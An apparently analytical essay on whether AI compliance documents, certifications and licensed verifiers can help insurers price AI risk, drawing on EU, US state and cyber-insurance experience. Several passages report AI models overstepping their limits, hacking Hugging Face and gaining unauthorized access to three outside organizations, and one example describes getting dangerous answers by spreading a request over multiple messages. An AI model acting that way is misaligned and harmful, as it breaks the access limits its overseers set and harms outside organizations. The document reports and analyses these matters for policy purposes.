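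### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The second track matters more to an insurer of frontier developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then also:

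- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers who don't sign can demonstrate compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

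A developer that signs the code writes a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of the safety frameworks that American states require. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has less freedom under the code than under the state laws because it must have independent evaluators examine the model. The exceptions are when the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when it cannot find qualified evaluators.

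According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must put the results in a Model Report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before placing the model on the market. BCLP says the deadlines for reporting serious incidents include two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the models that hacked Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The incident was not reported under California's rules.

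One commitment addresses the underwriter's earlier doubt about whether a head of safety has any real power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must describe the allocation in its Framework. An insurer could turn the report's detailed checklist for this into application questions. A safety team's budget is easier to verify than its real authority, though a developer can fund a team and ignore its advice.

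An insurer cannot get any of these reports from the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act obliges authorities to keep a developer's documentation confidential, as the code's transparency chapter notes (European Commission, 2025). Developers must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The developer may still give its insurer a copy, as with reports to the American states. The insurer should ask for exactly what the AI Office received, because a developer has more reason to be accurate in a report to a regulator that can fine it than in a questionnaire it completes only for the insurer. A court could also later compare the two copies.

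Signing the code of practice is weaker evidence of care than complying with a harmonized standard. According to the Council's text, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it must still do what the code requires.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Euractiv reported that it first used this power the same month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

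In October it emerged that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face hack, and the one to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while OpenAI was still testing its models internally.

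In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the American states.

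The prospect of such a fine makes the European documents more credible than the American ones. The episode also shows how little a developer's own documents may reveal, since a regulator with legal powers had to ask in a further round of questions how many incidents there had been. An insurer that relies on what developers volunteer should expect to learn less. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

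Enforcement may eventually give insurers better evidence than the reports do. Under the omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most products that a developer builds on its own model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and make a developer's promises of improvement legally binding. It must publish its decisions on such promises and on breaches, including the developer's name and any penalty. An insurance policy could require the developer to keep a binding promise, and the insurer could rely on the AI Office to enforce it. That would help only after something had gone wrong, and the AI Office may use what it collects in these investigations only to apply the Act.

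### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which means that it governs how an organization sets policies, assigns duties and reviews itself, and leaves the performance of its products to the organization. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clauses 4 and 5 require the organization to define which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and put senior managers in charge.
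- Clause 6 requires it to assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, and assess the possible consequences for individuals and society.
- Clauses 7 and 8 require competent staff, documentation and evidence that the organization has carried out its plans.
- Clauses 9 and 10 require it to measure the results, audit itself, report to senior management and correct what has gone wrong.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, specific practices for treating risks. They include a way for staff to report concerns, records of where training data came from, logs of what a system does, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The organization does not have to adopt them all. In a statement of applicability, it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. One control requires it to document how it tests its AI systems and to specify criteria for those tests, but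 the standard doesn't set the criteria or a passing score.

An accredited audit has two stages. Auditors from the certifying firm first read the organization's documents and judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the organization does what the documents describe. The organization must correct any serious failure before it can have the certificate, but it needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit at the end. A national accreditation body oversees the certifying firm.

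ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, adds rules for the certifiers. Their audit teams must understand AI technology and its risks. The standard also gives a method for calculating how many days an audit should take, which guards against certifiers winning customers by offering very short audits. The standard does not require certifiers to test a model. The first certificates are older than these rules, so an insurer should check whether the certifier has since been accredited under them.

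### What a certificate covers

The organization chooses whether its certificate covers the whole company, one department or a few products, and the auditors examine only what it covers. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Microsoft's certificate covers named products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google's covers products in its cloud and office software. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American audit firm, had certified its AI management system.

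The scope of a certificate can matter more to an insurer than the fact that the developer holds one. The models that hacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and a certificate for a finished chatbot service might not cover the research team that runs such tests. If a policy only requires the developer to "hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification", a certificate for its transcription software would be enough. The insurer would do better to name the activities that the scope must include, such as training, internal use and release. It could also ask for the statement of applicability and the auditors' reports, since the certificate doesn't show which controls the company left out or what failures the auditors found.

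### A certified developer with an unsafe model

Suppose a developer's criterion for releasing a model is that it refuses at least 95% of a list of 1,000 dangerous requests. The model refuses 970 of them. The responsible managers review the result, approve the launch and file the minutes. The auditors find a documented risk assessment, a criterion, a test, a result that meets the criterion and a decision by the responsible managers. The certifying firm then issues the certificate.

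But every request on the list was a single message in English. After the launch, users discover that the model usually gives the dangerous answer if they spread a request over several messages. The developer has followed its management system and still released an unsafe model. A competitor that tried longer conversations, found the weakness and postponed its launch would have taken more care over this risk, but it would fail the audit if it kept no record of its criteria or of who made the decision.

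Still, if the first developer had skipped its own test or launched after a score of 80%, competent auditors who sampled that decision should have found the breach. The standard also requires the developer to investigate the failure and improve its test, and the next surveillance audit should check whether it has done so. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a developer follows its own rules but, like compliance with a state safety framework, much weaker evidence that those rules are strict enough.

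On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate Anthropic announced in 2025 would have been valid in 2026, when one of its models gained access to the three outside organizations. The incident shows that a certified developer can still have a serious lapse in control, but one incident is not enough to tell whether certified developers have fewer accidents than others.

### Where the European standards stand

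ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission's FAQ says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The standard helps an organization manage its AI in line with objectives it chooses, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. A certified company that sells high-risk products would therefore have to show separately that it meets the Act, though it could reuse many procedures.

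The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a different standard for this purpose. That standard, EN 18286, specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to the Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonized standard on October 14, 2026, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

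How far EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity is less clear than the announcement suggests. Article 40 grants the presumption for the Act's requirements on high-risk products themselves, but the duty to have a quality management system is in a different section. A sentence the omnibus added to Article 40 refers to presumption for both sections. Either way, EN 18286 is tied more closely to legal requirements than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but both standards concern the organization, so a provider could follow EN 18286 and still sell a product that fails.

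An insurer would learn more about the product from standards in other areas on the Commission's list of ten, which include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The development of these standards has drawn criticism, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards under way are for high-risk systems. Article 40 would also allow harmonized standards for general-purpose models, but until someone writes them, a frontier developer has no standard for its models that carries a presumption of conformity.

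## The case that compliance gives insurers a signal they can use

Some people who study or sell AI insurance think the documents that companies produce to comply with these rules, or better ones like them, could persuade insurers to cover AI, even though lawmakers and standards bodies did not write the rules for insurers. Gregory Allen makes the fullest case in the CSIS report on insurers' retreat from AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the kind of verifier Allen recommends, sponsored the research.

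Allen starts from the premise that insurers are withdrawing from a risk they cannot see. More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI from their business policies, and by April 2026 state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of these requests. To explain the withdrawal, Allen uses a nine-part test of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. When Jia and colleagues applied the test to generative AI, it failed three parts outright: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, which underlies the observability gap. Allen considers the last failure the most fundamental because "every other failure becomes easier to repair once that one is fixed."

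An insurer learns little from loss records unless it also knows what precautions each firm was taking. If it knew, it could work out which precautions prevent claims, then charge less and offer more cover to the firms that take them. Better information would not shrink the largest possible loss, however, because a single faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Allen proposes a federal backstop for losses of that kind, under which the government would pay once private insurers and the AI industry had paid their share.

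Allen also points to the history of fire insurance in the United States, where insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association drafts model safety codes that states and cities adopt. Insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Allen writes, "The standard comes first, and the market forms around it." A shared standard also saves money, since one inspection can serve every insurer that a company approaches. But a fire inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, and Allen acknowledges that no widely accepted method exists for assessing a deployed AI system's risk in terms an underwriter can price. Allen wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to help the groups now drafting such methods agree on one.

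Cyber insurance is an awkward precedent for this case. Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Allen accepts this and blames the lack of verification, arguing that insurers priced the risk without reducing it because they could not see inside their customers' systems. That is plausible, but competition could cause the same problem even with verifiers. If a rival insurer will cover an unverified developer at nearly the same price, the developer has little reason to pay for verification.

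### How an independent verification organization works

Allen's main remedy for the observability gap is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers or systems against set safety outcomes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model that works roughly as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a chatbot for teenagers must not encourage self-harm.
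2. Private organizations work out how to test for that outcome and apply for licenses.
3. A developer hires one of them and gives it access to the product.
4. If the product passes, the developer can advertise the result and gains some legal benefit.

Fathom insists that an IVO must test the product with its own tools, not just confirm that the developer did what it promised. This would address the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 and the state safety frameworks, which let developers set their own tests. An IVO that tried longer conversations could have found the flaw that the certified developer in the earlier example missed.

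A stricter verifier would also reward care more. In the earlier example, the certificate lowered the premium of a firm that became careful by $1.5 million a year. Suppose instead that an IVO passes 95% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones. Verified firms would then cost the insurer an average of $2.2 million a year and unverified firms $5.8 million. A careless firm that became careful would raise its chance of passing by 90 percentage points and save 0.9 × $3.6 million, or about $3.2 million a year. That is about four-fifths of the $4 million in expected losses that its care prevents, and enough to make the $3 million safety program worth buying. These pass rates are invented, and real ones are not yet available because Connecticut's pilot, the first under state law, does not begin until July 2027.

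### What verification is worth in court

In CSIS's account, Connecticut is the only state that has enacted the model, though Virginia has ordered a study of it. Public Act 26-100, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, lets the Department of Consumer Protection license up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot. The state will set the outcomes, and the IVOs will devise technical criteria and check whether particular uses of AI meet them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and if they pass, the verification will carry a defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Its evaluation could give insurers their first independent evidence on whether verification works.

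Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, would offer developers much more. The attorney general would license the IVOs, and the law would presume that a developer with a verified product was not liable for harms in the risk category the IVO had checked. An injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, materially misled the IVO, or concealed material risks that came to light after verification. California's SB 813 proposed a safe harbor from liability for AI systems that licensed private bodies had certified.

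Liability shields like these make verification more attractive to developers, but they also make it harder for an insurer to infer care from it. Ordinary carelessness is not among Ohio's grounds for overcoming the presumption, so a developer that was careless but honest with its IVO would usually not have to pay. If the presumption defeated half the claims against verified firms in the numerical example, their average cost to the insurer would fall from $2.2 million to $1.1 million a year with no fewer accidents. A premium credit based on that saving would partly reward firms for being hard to sue. Connecticut's rule should pose less of this risk, as long as courts can still weigh the verification against evidence of carelessness.

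Ohio's bill would help insurers in other ways. A developer that misled its IVO could lose the presumption, so it would have a strong reason to be candid. The bill also requires records to be kept for ten years, and an insurer with an audit right could inspect the developer's copies after a claim. IVO staff could not work for the companies they verify or own shares in them. Allen cites this restriction as part of a reply to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who objects that developers would shop for lenient verifiers.

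A state could also encourage insurers to use verification without passing a new law. Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner, who regulates the largest insurance market in the country, press insurers to charge less for verified systems or to restore cover they have excluded. Allen expects this to create more demand for verification than any audit requirement now before a legislature. The discount would also be harder for competitors to undercut if most insurers in the state offered it.

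### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Fathom favors voluntary verification for harms to people and property, with access to insurance as one of the rewards. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make it so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every "very large" frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO. That means companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

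A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws let developers decide how strict their frameworks are. An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the total could soon exceed the maximum penalties under the state laws.

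The bill's timetable would suit an insurance policy:

- The IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot sit on bad findings.
- The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weaknesses.
- The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
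- If the IVO later decides that a favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

An insurer could require, as a condition of cover, that the developer resolve any adverse opinion within, say, 60 days. The developer would have to agree to share the opinions with the insurer. Both parties could then see a breach, and a court could confirm it from dated, signed documents.

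The bill's test of safety suits an insurer less well. A model passes if, with the developer's precautions in place, its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and carries a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, so the model passes easily. But an insurer that covered the disaster would have to pay for it and receive none of the benefits. The IVO's findings about particular weaknesses would therefore be more useful to an insurer than its overall verdict. Like the state safety frameworks, though, those findings would cover only catastrophic risk.

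An insurer would have almost no recourse against a careless IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from suits over catastrophic losses from models they have assessed, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The main sanction for an IVO is losing its license. The government must revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom considers this accountability for real-world results one of the bill's main strengths. Disasters are rare, though, so a lax IVO could keep its license for years unless officials used their power to order repeat assessments.

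The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no liability protection for developers, so verification under the bill would not lower an insurer's payouts the way Ohio's presumption would. According to the summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this clause targets.

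Congress has not passed the bill. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors have since released a revised outline. But in late November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reported that neither this bill nor the other leading proposals were moving. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

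### What insurers already ask for

Some insurers already use evidence about governance when they sell AI cover, although much of the information below comes from companies that sell insurance or certificates. CSIS, which sells neither, reports that underwriters at the specialist insurer Beazley require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover. These answers have the same limits as those on any other insurance application.

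Munich Re relies on measurement instead. Under its aiSure policies, it agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the AI system does worse. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the products it insures, a tool for screening mortgages. This approach works when a system makes many similar decisions that somebody can later mark right or wrong. Such a policy would be much harder to write for a rare catastrophe.

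Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) announces a partnership between Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance, and A-LIGN, which certifies companies under the standard. Armilla considers the certification alongside its own technical evaluation of how well a product performs, and it offers companies that go through A-LIGN "the potential to qualify for preferential terms." The announcement is good evidence that an insurer will look at a certificate. It is weak evidence that a certificate lowers the price, because Armilla does not promise any particular discount and both firms stand to gain if companies believe that certificates lead to cheaper insurance.

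Armilla cites as precedents insurers' use of ISO 27001 (information security) in cyber insurance and ISO 14001 (environmental management) in pollution insurance. Both are management-system standards, like ISO/IEC 42001. Their use shows that insurers find such certificates convenient, but insurers would find them convenient even if certified firms were no more careful than others.

Armilla also draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. An underwriter can ask whether a company follows it, but a policy that required "alignment" with it would invite disputes. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework offers no direct path to certification. The insurer would therefore have to persuade a court that a company's practices fell short of general guidance, which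 is much harder than proving that the company lacked a certificate.

### AIUC-1, a certificate designed for insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has gone furthest in tying cover to a certificate. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. CSIS reports that AIUC requires its insurance customers to hold an AIUC-1 certificate and covers them for up to $50 million each. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

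AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, according to Zeltser. An outside auditor collects evidence for an annual audit, and AIUC retests the agent quarterly between audits. The first auditor was Schellman, which also certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The evidence would show that the agent could use only approved tools and had transaction limits, and that the company logged each action. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority or open restricted data. The test report would record any failures and whether the company had fixed them.

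If the certificate works as AIUC describes, it comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what an insurer needs. The tests examine what the product does, they recur during the policy, and the insurer sees the results. A company that neglected its controls after buying cover would risk failing the next test, so the tests could reduce moral hazard as well as adverse selection. But Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The policy would have to refer to the tests as well as the certificate for a failed quarterly test to have immediate consequences.

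Zeltser also sees problems in how AIUC has set up the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Companies can satisfy some of the "Safety" and "Society" controls with documents alone. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. CSIS describes the quarterly evaluations as third-party, but according to Zeltser, AIUC runs them while also selling the insurance. Unlike accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, AIUC has no outside accreditor.

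AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This is a serious answer, since an ordinary certifier risks little more than its reputation when a client has an accident. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Some AI insurance companies arrange policies that others fund, as Armilla does with two syndicates at Lloyd's of London. These companies have less to lose from a bad certificate than an insurer that pays every claim itself. The reply also applies only to agents that AIUC both certifies and insures.

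The problem of scope is easier to solve in an insurance policy than in a certificate. AIUC can limit cover to the agent it has tested and require a new test when the company changes the underlying model or gives the agent new tools, but a customer who sees only the certificate has no such protection. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions treat both kinds of change as reasons to reassess.

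### Firms that use AI and firms that build frontier models

The specialist policies suit companies that use AI or sell particular AI products. Their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is a fraction of the cover reportedly held by OpenAI, which faces lawsuits worth billions. Better evidence of care might lower a frontier developer's premium without raising its limit by much. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for these developers. Insurers would also still fear thousands of simultaneous claims, even if they could observe every precaution.

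AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company properly controls the agent it builds on that model. A successful test of a refund agent likewise reveals little about how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic tested the model inside it. An insurer could therefore learn a good deal from AIUC-1 about a company that deploys an agent, but almost nothing about the frontier developer that supplied the model.

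In principle, developers should be easier to verify than the businesses that use their models. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, introduced generative AI cover in October 2024 for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for users of services such as ChatGPT. Allen explains that an underwriter can check training data and testing more easily when the customer controls the model. Frontier developers are an exception for now. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the newest models, partly because developers had restricted access and the models had become too advanced for the public tests. This supports Allen's case for IVOs, since a licensed verifier with a legal right of access could examine models that are closed to insurers.

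OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so the parent keeps most of its incentive to take care, and a discount for holding a certificate would only move money within the group. Outside reinsurers that took on part of the captive's risk would need the same evidence as any other insurer.

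Compliance documents may be most useful to insurers that have no contract with a frontier developer. Except in intellectual property claims, where developers often protect their customers, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that other developers' terms are similar. If a faulty model harms a hospital's patients, the hospital and its insurer may therefore bear most of the cost. The hospital's insurer cannot put a condition in the developer's policy or demand an audit of the developer's safety team, but it can read a published transparency report or the public summary of an IVO's findings and charge the hospital less for choosing a model from a developer that seems more careful.

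## The case that compliance records paperwork and not safety

For more than twenty years, insurers have sold companies cover against hacking and data theft while seeing little of how well those companies protect their computers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, conclude from that history that liability insurance will do little to make AI safer. They expect insurers to price AI cover on crude measures such as a firm's size and sector. Those measures may keep an insurer solvent, but a developer that spent more on safety would pay much the same premium. A certificate or safety framework could then be on file with the insurer without giving anyone a reason to be careful.

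### What the government hoped cyber insurance would do

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data began to sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. In a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

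In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to make the cybersecurity insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would promote computer security as they had promoted sprinklers and smoke detectors. Insurers could use their claims records to find out which precautions prevented losses, and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They also renewed policies every year, while a new regulation could take many years. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue more generally that government regulators usually know no more than anyone else about the conduct they regulate and are not paid for results.

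The market did grow. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never identified a reliable set of precautions or rewarded companies for taking them.

### Questionnaires that nobody checked

Cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. They typically asked whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had left this switched off for some old accounts, which an attacker could use to get in. It could also truthfully report that it encrypted its data, even if it did so badly. Insurers could learn so little from the answers about how a company had configured its defenses that most set premiums by revenue and sector, and companies learned that better security hardly affected the price.

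In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, a 2025 book based partly on 70 interviews with underwriters, brokers, lawyers and security experts, Talesh reports that insurers rarely verified a small or medium-sized company's application answers until it made a claim. One broker said that insurers dropped another question from the application whenever a new competitor entered the market.

A former security chief told Talesh about a company that had answered yes to about forty questions, including whether it had a written security plan and did annual risk assessments. The person who filled in the form didn't know the answers and assumed that yes was expected. At the next renewal the company changed answers to no, and the security chief warned the finance chief to expect a higher premium. The insurer lowered the premium and didn't ask about the changes. This is only one company, and prices were falling generally,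 so better answers might have earned a larger cut. Still, an insurer that used the answers to set the price would surely have asked why they had changed.

Some insurers also paid security firms to scan applicants' networks from the outside. These scans missed weaknesses inside the network and at the contractors that stored a company's data. They could also count against a careful company, because some companies set traps that look like weak points to catch intruders, and a scanner may report these as flaws. Several insurers and brokers told Talesh that they often did not share the results with applicants, who therefore could not fix the problems found.

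Talesh also examined how 26 cyber policies treated privacy and data-security rules. These policies are the nearest parallel to an AI policy that refers to SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Fifteen referred to the federal law on health data, but only one of these included anything about how to comply with it. None of the 26 offered an incentive for complying with any of the rules. Insurers could have written these legal duties into their contracts, but almost all the policies instead covered the fines and penalties that followed a breach, wherever the law allowed it and the customer had committed no crime.

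### Why insurers settle for paperwork

In a 2022 article, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, another scholar of insurance law, had already questioned whether insurers regulate well in any field. Trout lists the skeptics' evidence: insurers that fail to control moral hazard, fail to coordinate with one another, charge too little to win customers, and encourage those customers to tick boxes or hide information. Even when an insurer reduces its own losses by persuading customers to resume half of the precautions they dropped because they were insured, the public is still worse off than if nobody had bought insurance.

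Competition between insurers explains much of this record. In the earlier example, an insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones charges both $4 million a year, although a careful one costs it only $2 million. Suppose a thorough $300,000 inspection would tell them apart. The insurer that pays for it must charge a careful developer at least $2.3 million to break even. If the developer shows that quote to a rival, the rival can infer that the developer passed and offer $2.1 million without inspecting. The first insurer has then paid for the inspection and lost the customer. An insurer that expects this will not inspect, and the careful developer keeps paying $4 million.

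Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers also face pressure from brokers and clients, who want light assessments, and that many cyber insurers keep using questionnaires for fear of upsetting them.

Compliance documents avoid the free-rider problem among insurers, because the developer pays for the document once and shows it to every insurer. But a worthless certificate avoids that problem too. The developer still gets its discount, the broker still closes the sale, and the underwriter still has something to put in the file. Because disasters are so rare, the insurer may take decades to notice that the certificate was worthless.

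Talesh's book builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws. Employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of effort without asking whether they worked. Talesh argues that legislators and regulators now defer to cyber insurers' practices in the same way, with no evidence that those practices improve security. AI certificates could gain authority in a similar way if insurers accept them because regulators recognize them, and regulators then cite the insurers' acceptance as evidence of the certificates' value. Armilla's argument that insurers already use ISO 27001 in cyber insurance is a mild form of this reasoning.

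### Why the skeptics want the state to act

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules that apply before any harm occurs are likely to change how developers test and protect their systems. They want regulators to require tests, audits and reports of AI harms, because they think insurers will not gather this information themselves. Companies hide their failures, and even insurers' claims files may omit which safeguards were in place, partly because lawyers fear the record would help the other side in court. The federal government waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff think it could have begun twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to collect the information.

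Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's SB 53 and call the state wise to have turned from liability to reporting. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that more liability would lead developers to buy more insurance, and that insurers would then concentrate on limiting lawsuits.

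SB 53 enacts only part of what Schwarcz and Wolff recommend, since it requires no audits and few incidents reach its reporting threshold. The Illinois law is closer to their proposal because it requires a yearly audit. But the auditor checks a developer against a framework the developer wrote, so the audit could become another box-ticking exercise. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. The state's advantage is that it can force a developer and all its competitors to be audited, whereas a developer that dislikes an insurer's inspection can buy its policy elsewhere.

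### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that AI differs from computer security. Almost all cyber incidents are deliberate, and attackers change their methods, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. AI can also cause harm by accident, and accidents might be easier to predict. But Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that this will help insurers much outside narrow, well-established uses, because the technology changes so quickly. They add that AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, so insurers have less chance to build expertise in one place.

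Customer size is one difference that favors AI insurers. The worst of Talesh's evidence concerns small and medium-sized companies, while some of the largest received much closer attention. One security expert told Talesh that nobody can provide $120,000 worth of security out of a $20,000 premium. For a developer paying a $4 million premium, $120,000 would be only 3%. An insurer could therefore afford to inspect a frontier developer properly, if it could find inspectors who understood the models and could keep rivals from exploiting the results. But because there are so few frontier developers, the insurer would have few claims to learn from when deciding what the inspectors should look for.

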